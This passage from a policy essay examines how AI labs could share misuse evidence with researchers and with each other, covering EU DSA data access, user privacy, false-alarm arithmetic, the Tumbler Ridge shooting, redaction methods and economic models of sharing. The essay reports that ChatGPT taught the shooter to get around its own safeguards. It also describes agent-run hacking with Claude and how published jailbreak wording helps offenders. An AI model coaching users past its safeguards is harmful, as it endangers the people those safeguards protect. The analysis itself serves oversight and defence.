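The conditions are strict. Applicants must belong to a research institution, protect the data and ask only for what they need, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). They must be studying "systemic risks", such as illegal content or threats to elections, or how well a platform reduces them. They must also publish their results free of charge. This rule suits most research but would be difficult to apply to a study of which jailbreaks still work.

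The non-profit AlgorithmWatch applied for data about chatbots and the coming European Parliament elections on 17 February 2024, the day the rules were supposed to take effect. The procedure didn't start working until 20 months later. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a new request that AlgorithmWatch made the week it did, about whether Google's AI summaries keep people from visiting news sites.

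Goanta and Iamnitchi were on a team that applied for TikTok data on hidden political advertising in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot on how the procedure should work. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. The researchers hadn't proved that they were eligible, although they worked full time at two universities, because they had sent documents in a language the regulator doesn't officially use. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure and that a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officers need to help write it.

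Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported an official's remark that no researcher had obtained data yet. That was still true in mid-September, judging by *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Part of the delay arises because the work is concentrated in one country. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered.

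The Commission has at least shown that it will act when companies resist sharing public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for giving researchers access and allowed six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The law may therefore restore some of the access that Twitter once gave voluntarily, about three years after Twitter ended it.

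On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings it at least partly under Article 40. It is the first chatbot covered in its own right, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The duties start in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties clearly cover ChatGPT's search function, but that it is unsettled whether they also cover conversations that don't search the web. Lawyers could argue that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

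A researcher might use this route to study how propagandists used ChatGPT before a European election. It would help much less with a case like GTG-1002, because Anthropic's Claude isn't a designated service and the hackers were running an agent, not searching the web. OpenAI could also object to some requests, because the DSA lets a company ask for changes to a request if providing the data would seriously weaken its security or expose trade secrets. A lab could make that claim about almost any record of a safeguard failing.

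### Forms of access

Researchers don't all need the same records. The options below run from published figures, which anyone could use, to supervised work on the originals.

| Form of access | What researchers would see | What they could find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | Numbers of bans, repeat offenders and safeguard failures | Trends, and roughly how common some misuse is | The lab decides what to count |
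| Case archives | Selected operations, with users' identities removed | How attackers worked, and how cases differ between labs | The lab chooses the cases |
| Restricted test sets | Real jailbreaks without the accounts behind them | Whether an attack works on several models | No information about the harm done |
| Analyses run by the lab | Results of a study that the researcher designed | How often a particular safeguard fails | Researchers can't easily tell whether records are missing |
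| Supervised work on raw records | Transcripts and logs in a secure setting | Whether a lab's account of a case is right | Slow, expensive and the most intrusive |

Published statistics would take labs the least work, but they couldn't resolve the argument about how much of GTG-1002's work Claude did. A few people would need to read the logs to settle that. National statistics offices already let researchers work with confidential records in secure facilities, where staff check results before researchers can take them out. A lab could do something similar for disputed cases and rely on less demanding forms of access for everything else.

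The terms of researchers' access matter as much as the records they can see. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, for example, the performance of OpenAI's safeguards was off limits. Researchers also can't serve as much of a check on a company if they need its permission to publish. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require such permission and heavily restrict access.

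Strauss and colleagues prefer standardised access to labs' monitoring data through an API and argue that existing monitoring tools make this increasingly practical. They think companies will probably need some protection from liability first.

### Who counts as a researcher

Most of the people who publicly questioned the GTG-1002 report would have trouble meeting the DSA's conditions. A security specialist who writes under a pseudonym has no university to vouch for them, and a consultant may have clients with a commercial interest in the findings. Looser rules would admit more people who could do useful work, but also people who want working jailbreaks to sell. The risk depends on the form of access, so a person could reasonably qualify for a test set without qualifying to read transcripts.

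Choosing who decides on access is harder. OpenAI's programme for trusted cybersecurity defenders gives some idea of what happens when a lab decides alone. The programme provides models that refuse fewer security requests, not evidence of misuse, but OpenAI faces the same problem of telling defenders from attackers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the original scheme. OpenAI expanded it in August 2026 under the name Daybreak, while many defenders were complaining about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

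Later that month some members lost their access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports losing access without warning after more than a month. Support staff blamed a technical fault affecting a limited number of people and told the user to apply again. The new application was marked unverified or ineligible, and support said it couldn't change the result. Two others in the thread reported similar problems.

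OpenAI confirms on its help page that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and it calls this "our error". It also says reapplying doesn't guarantee approval and support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

Some of the people affected may never have met the requirements, but they couldn't find out because OpenAI didn't tell them which one they had failed. The incident doesn't look like an attempt to silence critics, and the thread doesn't show that the people affected were safety researchers. But a researcher halfway through a study of a lab's safeguards could lose months of work the same way, and couldn't tell whether the cause was a software fault or retaliation.

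Goanta and Iamnitchi never got any data, but the Irish regulator told them which criteria they had failed, and they could correct the application or challenge the decision in court. An AI regime could keep those rights and be quicker if the regulator approved researchers once for several requests. Article 40 currently requires a separate application for each platform.

An independent committee could also decide which researchers get access. Facebook tried a version of this in 2018 with Social Science One, a project in which outside academics helped choose who would receive its data. The data arrived late. In 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its US users, after a researcher at the University of Urbino noticed that the figures didn't match one of the company's public reports. Whoever approves the researchers will also need the power to check that the lab has given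 them complete records.

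## The case for sharing less, and ways to protect what is shared

People who want labs to share less worry first about the privacy of users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Complete records would include much that users typed because they thought nobody else would read it. They also worry that a detailed account of how someone misused a model will teach others to do the same.

### Private conversations and the state

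Moore and colleagues cite survey results in which 24 percent of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health. The chat logs they collected cover sexual role-play, psychedelic drugs, psychiatric misdiagnoses and thoughts of suicide. The users or their families chose to share those logs, but people whose conversations set off a lab's filter don't get that choice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with reviewing disturbing messages, and a woman who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

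Police who want a user's conversations normally have to go through a legal process, and the company can refuse a faulty request. Such requests are growing fast. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in 62 of them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620 between those two periods.

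When a company volunteers a case, no judge has reviewed it first. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), which is more than the number of content requests governments made in the previous six months. An agency that receives transcripts to prevent massacres could also later ask for the transcripts of people planning a protest, and labs have users in countries where criticising the government is a crime.

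### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, and 100 of them are planning serious violence. The company has a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

The detector flags 90 offenders and about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent users, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. If the company referred every flagged user to the police, the police would investigate about eleven innocent people for each offender.

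The general formula for the share of correct flags is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of users who are offenders (here 0.0001), s is the share of offenders the detector catches (0.9) and f is the share of innocent users it flags (0.001). Catching more offenders hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 9 percent of flags would be correct. Cutting the false flags to 0.01 percent of innocent users would raise the figure to 47 percent.

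Labs don't refer every flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small number of cases go to a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If reviewers in the example dismissed 95 percent of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 10 percent of the right ones, the company would refer 81 offenders and 50 innocent people, a much better ratio than without review. But staff would have read the private conversations of about 1,000 innocent people, and 19 of the 100 offenders would still not be referred.

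These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real ones aren't public. As Rijo pointed out, the company gave its total without saying how many conversations it came from, which countries were involved or how many referrals led to charges. We can't tell from the total alone whether most of the 200 referrals were right.

False alarms are much less of a problem when the material itself is illegal. Software can check a file against known abuse images, but it can't tell from a violent sentence what the writer intends to do. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026.

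The example also creates a problem for privacy advocates, because someone has to examine flagged people's conversations to show that a detector flags too many innocent people.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before apparently killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and hadn't told the police.

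O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had flagged the account, and staff had considered whether to ban it and whether to report it. They banned it but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It passed that account to the police.

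People still disagree about how clear the warning was. The Government of British Columbia (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats". CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, describes the flagged conversations as scenarios involving gun violence, which could be anything from a plan to fiction. Lawsuits allege that staff recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. The province filed its own suit in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

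Later that month, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that an American journalist had published some of the conversations, which showed that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. O'Leary hadn't mentioned this in the letter. Whatever the reason, keeping the transcripts private had also kept a failure of OpenAI's product out of the debate for seven months.

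By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria so that staff could refer a user who hadn't discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary said OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause accounts after several such chats (Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026)). It will publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

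Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives and threatened to regulate. In March, Solomon asked the company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should see it, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The federal government also considered bringing chatbots under its planned online safety law, as Owen and Hayes (2026) had urged in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*.

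Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, gives the main civil-liberties reply. Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have done more good than a ban, but argues that a low threshold for reporting would expose innocent users to police investigations and push companies to monitor everyone more closely. The same logic would presumably apply to email, text messages and documents stored online. Geist would instead make companies publish their standards for contacting the police, have the government set uniform ones if those are too strict, and require annual figures on disclosures. JCCF (2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, goes further, arguing that the proposals, together with a bill widening the state's access to personal data, would normalise government access to private AI conversations. People in distress might then stop confiding in chatbots, and a chance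 to steer them towards help would be lost.

Two other cases show what can follow a referral. In Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. He had also been harassing her directly, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days over messages about killing his son. His lawyer denies the charge and says OpenAI supplied the man's messages but not ChatGPT's answers.

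An officer in the Florida case also saw only the user's side. This is a strange way to protect privacy, because it exposes everything the user wrote while hiding the chatbot's replies. A court can't tell from the user's messages alone whether the chatbot had suggested a violent story or encouraged a threat. The omission is serious because Moore and colleagues found enough cases in their logs of chatbots encouraging violent thoughts.

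Tumbler Ridge makes a strong case for reporting some users whose messages fall short of an explicit plan. It doesn't show where the threshold for reporting should be, because people are judging from one banned account that they now know belonged to a killer. To judge the decision fairly, they would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and what those users went on to do. Calling the police about all of them looks obviously right if there were ten, but not if there were 10,000. Geist's annual figures would help only if they included outcomes as well as the number of referrals.

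### Lessons for the next offender

The hard part of getting past a model's safeguards is often finding wording that works. Once a lab publishes that wording, anyone can paste it into a chatbot. The lab can fix its own model before publishing, but the wording may still work on other companies' models and on downloaded copies of open-weight models. If it gets a model to help make a dangerous pathogen, even one capable reader could use it to do serious harm.

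Details about detection help offenders too. If a lab reveals that it linked 40 accounts through a shared payment card, the next group will use a different card for each account. Offenders can be attentive readers of these reports. The Russian espionage group whose AI agents kept reworking its malware could easily have had those agents read threat reports as well.

This is a problem for Geist's proposal. If a company published a rule that it calls the police only when a user names a target, a method and a time, a careful offender would leave one out. OpenAI's April policy handles this reasonably well. It explains when the company contacts the police and lists general kinds of detection tools, such as classifiers and blocklists, but doesn't disclose what triggers them.

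The case for sharing less has limits, because offenders can learn from their own bans, from each other and, apparently in the case of the Tumbler Ridge shooter, from ChatGPT. Secrecy also keeps lessons from defenders, especially small developers with whom the labs don't share privately. It's hard to measure whether sharing helps offenders or defenders more, because copycats seldom explain where they got an idea. A sensible lab would therefore ask which group gains more from a particular detail. Romance scammers already know their scripts, so publishing the scripts mostly helps the victims, who don't. Only a few safety teams can fix a working pathogen jailbreak, so sharing it more widely can only make the problem worse.

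### Redaction and re-identification

The most familiar protection is to redact names, addresses and other identifying details before sharing a record. Redaction works poorly on long, personal texts. In 2006 the internet company AOL released three months of searches by about 650,000 people, with each name replaced by a number. Reporters at the New York Times soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches.

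Even records without any text can identify people. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, studied film ratings that Netflix had published for about 500,000 anonymous subscribers. An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and roughly when they were made could pick out that subscriber's record in 99 percent of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

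AI has made it easier to identify people from redacted or pseudonymous text. In 2026 Tianshi Li used ordinary AI models with web search on redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with scientists. The models linked six of the 24 interviews Li tested to particular scientific works, and so to their authors. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous online profiles automatically in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. In their best result, they found 68 percent of the true matches, and nine out of ten of their guesses were right.

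Outsiders may also have parts of the original conversations. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot websites and found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts. Among the general-purpose chatbots, 11 of the 13 that leaked this material also leaked email addresses. A tracking company with a user's email address and exact prompt could identify the user by finding the same words in a redacted transcript.

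Heavier redaction reduces the risk but removes evidence. The logs that Moore and colleagues received already redacted lacked demographic details, so they can't show whether younger users were at greater risk. In a hacking case, company names and network addresses are much of the evidence, and without them a researcher can't check whether the model broke into a real system or falsely reported success.

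### Counts, summaries and secure rooms

**Minimum group sizes.** A lab can release only counts, not individual records, and leave out any group with fewer than, say, 20 accounts. This rule is easy to understand but fails if readers can compare releases. If one table counts 25 users who asked about a poison and another counts 24 such users who don't work at a certain hospital, readers can work out that one hospital employee asked about it. The rule also removes the rarest cases, which may be the most dangerous, such as an operation by a single group like GTG-1002.

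**Differential privacy** deals with the comparison problem by adding random noise to published results. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

This means that adding or removing one person can hardly change what anyone sees. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but requires more noise. For a count to which each person contributes at most one, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the published count will typically be off by about ten.

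That error hardly matters if 5,000 users tried a popular jailbreak, but if four users got help with a pathogen, the published number might be 15 or −3. The protection also weakens with each new result a lab releases about the same people, so the lab has to limit how many questions it answers. And a transcript with enough noise to hide its author would be useless for working out how a safeguard failed.

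**Automated summaries.** Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). The company's model, Claude, notes the topic and other features of each conversation. Software groups similar conversations, and Claude describes each group, with instructions to leave out private details. The system drops groups that are too small, and Claude checks the descriptions for private details before analysts see them. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

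Clio can find misuse that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic used it to spot a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each request looked harmless. Clio also found false alarms, such as a safety filter reacting to combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. Reducing such errors helps privacy as well as security, since staff have fewer innocent conversations to read.

But summaries lose the exact wording that got past a safeguard, and the minimum size removes rare cases here too. Summaries can also be wrong, because an AI model writes them. If an attacker disguised a hacking job as routine maintenance well enough to fool Claude, Claude may well summarise it that way. An outside researcher who saw only the summary would repeat the mistake.

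**Secure rooms.** Records can also stay where they are held while researchers analyse them. OpenSAFELY, a system for studying English health records, lets researchers write their code on dummy data. The system then runs the code on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. In 2020 Williamson and colleagues used it to study the risk of dying from Covid-19 among 17 million adults without moving anyone's records. A lab could similarly let researchers write code on invented transcripts, run it on real misuse logs, and check the results before releasing them.

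Code can count how often users return after a ban, but somebody usually has to read the conversation to understand why a model was fooled. That still intrudes on the user's privacy, though far fewer people read the conversation. Other researchers also can't inspect the evidence behind the published result unless they too have access to the room.

**Delay** protects investigations and gives companies time to fix a flaw. It doesn't protect privacy, because a transcript about someone's illness is just as intimate a year later. It also makes indicators nearly useless to defenders, who need them while attackers are still using the same domains.

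| Method | A question researchers could still answer | A question they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | When in a conversation did the model stop refusing? | Did the attack on a named company really succeed? |
| Minimum group sizes | Which common scams are growing? | What did one state hacking group do? |
| Differential privacy | Roughly how many people used a popular jailbreak? | Did anyone get help with a rare weapon? |
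| Automated summaries | What kinds of misuse do filters overlook? | Which words got past the safeguard? |
| Secure rooms | How much of an operation did the model carry out? | Can an outsider without access repeat the analysis? |
| Delay | Did last year's fix reduce misuse? | What are attackers doing this week? |

A lab can combine these methods, and the dispute over OpenAI's threshold would be a good test case. Researchers in a secure room could read a random sample of the accounts OpenAI banned for violence in 2025, with names removed and both sides of each conversation intact. They could apply the old and new referral rules to each account without knowing what its user did later. A separate team could check the names against court records and report back only whether each person had faced charges for violence. The researchers would then merge small groups and publish totals.

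The study would roughly estimate how many more people the new rule sends to the police for each additional threat it catches. Court records would miss violence that police never discovered, and attacks are so rare that even a large sample might contain none. A few strangers would also read some very private conversations, but they would read a sample to test the rule. Solomon, by contrast, asked OpenAI to reconsider a year of flagged messages for referral to the police before anyone had published that estimate.

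## Whether rivals contribute or free-ride

Redaction and secure rooms protect only the records that labs agree to share. Unless the law requires disclosure, each lab decides whether to share a case, and most of the benefit goes to others. Every member of an exchange among competitors therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means benefiting from what others share without contributing itself.

### An exchange between four labs

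Suppose four labs set up an exchange for misuse evidence. A lab that contributes has to use staff time to write up the case, risk a leak and admit that its safeguards failed. Together, these leave it, say, 3 units worse off. Each of the other labs gains 2 units, because it can look for the same offender and fix the same weakness.

If all four labs contribute, each receives 6 from the others and loses 3 by contributing, so it gains 3 overall. A lab that withholds while the others contribute gains 6. If no other lab contributes, a lab loses 3 by contributing and nothing by withholding. Whatever the others do, a lab is better off by 3 if it withholds. If all four reason this way, none contributes and each gets 0.

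The obvious fix is to give nothing to labs that contribute nothing.

| Other labs that contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from withholding if everyone can read | Gain from withholding if only contributors can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

When the other three labs contribute, a lab now gets a payoff of 3 for contributing and 0 for not contributing. But contributing is the better choice only if at least two other labs also contribute, so an exchange that starts with one willing lab may never grow. It helps if several labs commit at the same time, as the Frontier Model Forum's six members did when they signed their agreement.

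The rule also requires someone to know which labs are withholding cases. A lab that submits nothing may be hiding its cases, may have failed to notice them, or may not have had any. A lab could also submit one uninformative case a year to keep its access.

A worse side effect of the rule is that it would permanently shut out independent researchers, who have no incidents to trade because they don't run a chatbot that criminals use. Shutting out a lab can make sense because the lab may start contributing to get back in, but researchers can't respond that way, so excluding them produces no extra evidence. A start-up with few users has much the same problem.

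### Two models of sharing between firms

Rivals can have reasons besides competition and embarrassment to hold back. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that firms may refuse to share even when sharing costs them nothing and they don't gain from each other's misfortunes.

Their model has two firms, each with one set of data to protect. Firm i loses a fixed amount L if someone breaches its data. It spends x on security and shares a fraction θ of what it learns, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The chance of a breach, P, falls as the firm spends more and as its partner, firm j, shares more, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. Help from the partner also makes the firm's own spending less valuable, or at least no more valuable. Each firm chooses its spending to minimise its expected loss plus what it spends:

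P(xᵢ, θⱼxⱼ) × Lᵢ + xᵢ

If an outside body could force the firms to share, both would be better off, because they could get the same protection for less money. But each would still spend too little, since it ignores the benefit to its partner. In one numerical example, the two firms spend 18 in total without sharing. With partial sharing they spend about 13, although about 15 would be best for the pair. Sharing can even make a firm less secure. In another example, a firm's chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent, because it relies on its partner and spends less itself.

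If the firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing, because a partner that receives more help cuts its own spending and then has less to send back. Suppose OpenAI shares so many jailbreaks that Google cuts the team that looks for them. OpenAI then gets fewer jailbreaks from Google as a result of sharing its own.

The firms in this model choose only once, while labs deal with each other for years and can stop helping a partner that gives nothing back. This makes the model too pessimistic about labs, but it is also too optimistic in another way, because its firms suffer their own losses. When a scammer uses a chatbot, the victim is usually someone other than the lab, so the lab has less reason to spend money on the problem.

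Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses other members suffer, minus a fixed subsidy. This would make a firm care about its partner's losses as much as its own. In theory, it works if the exchange can verify every loss and knows how spending affects each firm's risk. An AI exchange couldn't meet those conditions, because nobody can calculate how much of a victim's loss came from one lab's failure to share a jailbreak.

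*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two companies that sell similar products first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A company that shares may lose customers if news of its breaches leaks out. But sharing can also increase demand, because customers have more confidence in a company when they know that its competitor is helping it prevent breaches.

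Under these assumptions, each company shares some of its information. When one shares, its rival's product becomes more attractive and the rival can raise its price, which lets the first company raise its own. Close competitors share more because they gain most from weaker price competition. Bigger companies also share more because they earn the higher price on more sales.

The result depends on two conditions. If sharing reduces demand for the rival's product, nobody shares. Companies also have less reason to share if security costs grow with sales and sharing lowers those costs for the rival, because the rival can then cut its prices.

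AI labs may not meet either condition well. Customers can't reward a lab for sharing if they don't know about it, and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish how much each member contributes. Filters that check every request cost more as usage grows, so a tip that leads to a cheaper filter lowers a rival's cost per request. But a terrible attack involving one lab's model could turn customers and governments against all labs, so every lab has some interest in its rivals' safeguards.

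Gal-Or and Ghose find that companies share less than would be best for society, even when sharing is profitable. A body that coordinates them to maximise their joint profits gets them to share more, but still too little, because it ignores the benefit to customers. An industry body such as the Forum would have the same problem, and the people whose benefit it ignored would include victims of misuse. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that a company shares more if it commits first and expects a rival to follow, so a large lab might be able to start an exchange by publicly promising to contribute.

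### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has run something close to the open exchange in the four-lab example. After Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 sharing law"), the government set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the cybersecurity agency CISA now runs. Participants' computers send indicators, such as malicious network addresses, to CISA, which passes them on to the other participants. Federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners can join for free and don't have to contribute any indicators.

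Few participants in the programme contributed at first. Only two of 188 shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG).

The yearly totals in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) look much more erratic:

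| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Sharing collapsed in 2022 largely because one federal agency, which had shared about nine million items, stopped. The recovery in 2024 came from one cybersecurity company that joined in March of that year. It supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. This reliance on one company qualifies the conclusion in Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024.

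Rivalry can't explain all of this apparent free-riding, because federal agencies don't compete for customers and they held back too. CISA officials told the auditors that some agencies didn't want to spend money preparing their data for outsiders, and that others thought they had nothing unique to offer. Much commercial security software also couldn't produce files in the right format. So at least part of the obstacle to contributing is the work involved, which an exchange can reduce more easily than it can reduce competition.

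In the 2020 audit, 11 of the 17 participants who gave feedback said that the indicators they received lacked the background needed to decide what to do. Some also received false alarms. An address with no explanation may belong to a hacker or to a harmless company whose server a hacker once used, and a defender who blocks it can cut off real customers.

Poor material may help explain why the number of non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024, even though the service is free and they can use it without contributing. An earlier audit criticized CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants who contribute data, as FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* and The Record reported. The private participants interviewed for the 2025 audit called AIS useful, but only ten of the 135 participants that the auditors approached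 gave any feedback.

### What is known about ISACs and the Forum

There is little public data on which ISAC members contribute. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10 percent of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, while about 48 percent said it notified no one. But the survey is very old, and many of those companies may not have belonged to an ISAC. Both economic papers called for proper studies of how much members actually share.

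The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members "successfully shared" all the kinds of information their agreement covers. The most pessimistic prediction, that rivals left to themselves will share nothing, therefore doesn't hold for these six companies.

But the Forum's statement would also be true if one lab supplied nearly everything and the other five mostly read it. AIS appeared to be thriving in 2021, a year before it lost one agency and over 90 percent of its volume. The Forum could show how evenly its members contribute, without naming anyone, by publishing how many contributed each quarter and what share of the items came from the largest contributor. If that share were 80 percent, the exchange could collapse if that one member left.

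### Why labs aren't like banks

FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so a bank could probably contribute nothing for years without the others minding. In a group of six labs, each will notice if another never contributes, so labs can put pressure on each other in a way that banks can't. A small group is also more fragile, because each member holds a large part of the evidence and nobody can replace a lab that leaves.

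Labs also compete closely, selling similar products to many of the same customers. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, this competition encourages sharing. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left rivalry out of their model, but they point out that a firm has one more reason not to share if its profits rise when a competitor suffers a breach. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the case. A lab has much more reason to share evidence of distillation than to share a failure that might send its business customers to a rival and might also lead to lawsuits.

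The biggest difference may be that one offender can use several models. Suppose a hacking group plans its attacks with ChatGPT and writes its malware with Claude. OpenAI sees the plans but not the malware. If it shares the group's payment details and Anthropic finds a matching account, Anthropic can send back what it saw. OpenAI then learns something about its own case that other labs' reports couldn't have told it. In the four-lab example, if a match like this were worth 4 to the lab that contributed, that lab would gain 1 more by contributing than by withholding, whatever the other labs did.

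There won't always be a match, and a lab may have a selfish reason not to look for one. If it bans a group that is misusing its model and tells nobody, the group may do all its work on a competitor's model instead, leaving the competitor to deal with the problem.

### Getting labs to contribute

The experience of AIS suggests that it would be a bad idea for an exchange to count items, for example by setting a quota of ten cases per member a year. One company multiplied the programme's volume almost tenfold, and millions of indicators are of little use if members can't tell which ones matter. A quota would also be unfair to a lab that had few incidents because its safeguards worked, and it would tempt other labs to split one case into five.

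It would make more sense to require that when one lab shares a jailbreak, every other member tests it on its own models and reports the result within a week. A lab with no incidents to report can do this as well as any other. If members gave each other permission, they could also check a lab's result by trying the jailbreak on its public model.

Anonymous submission reduces embarrassment, but it isn't enough to get participants to contribute. CISA removes sources' names before passing on indicators through its Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program, and few participants contributed anyway. Among six labs, removing names would do little to hide the source, and full anonymity would make it impossible to reward contributors or exclude the rest. An exchange could still do both if its staff, but not its members, knew who sent what.

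Paid analysts would do the work of sharing. CISA had no staff dedicated to AIS in 2017 and 2018. The programme's manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018, and some participants asked for training in how to send information back. AIS had other faults, so the audits can't show that more staff would have fixed this, but it's hard to see how it could have worked without them. Running AIS costs about $1 million a month on average. Six labs could cover that for $2 million a year each, which is very little for companies of their size.

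In the four-lab example, suppose analysts do the write-up and reduce the burden of contributing from 3 to 1. A lab still does better by withholding. If the analysts also send the lab an analysis, worth 2, of its own case, it does better by 1 if it contributes, whatever the others do. Labs then contribute to get help with their own cases, so the exchange doesn't need to exclude anybody and can let researchers read the evidence without giving labs a reason to hold back.

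Government intelligence could serve as a reward in the same way. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts which work on AI security mattered most. The respondents ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper also recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with labs, but this is informed opinion and doesn't show that the offer would make labs contribute. Some of the people behind the paper also work for companies that sell AI security services.

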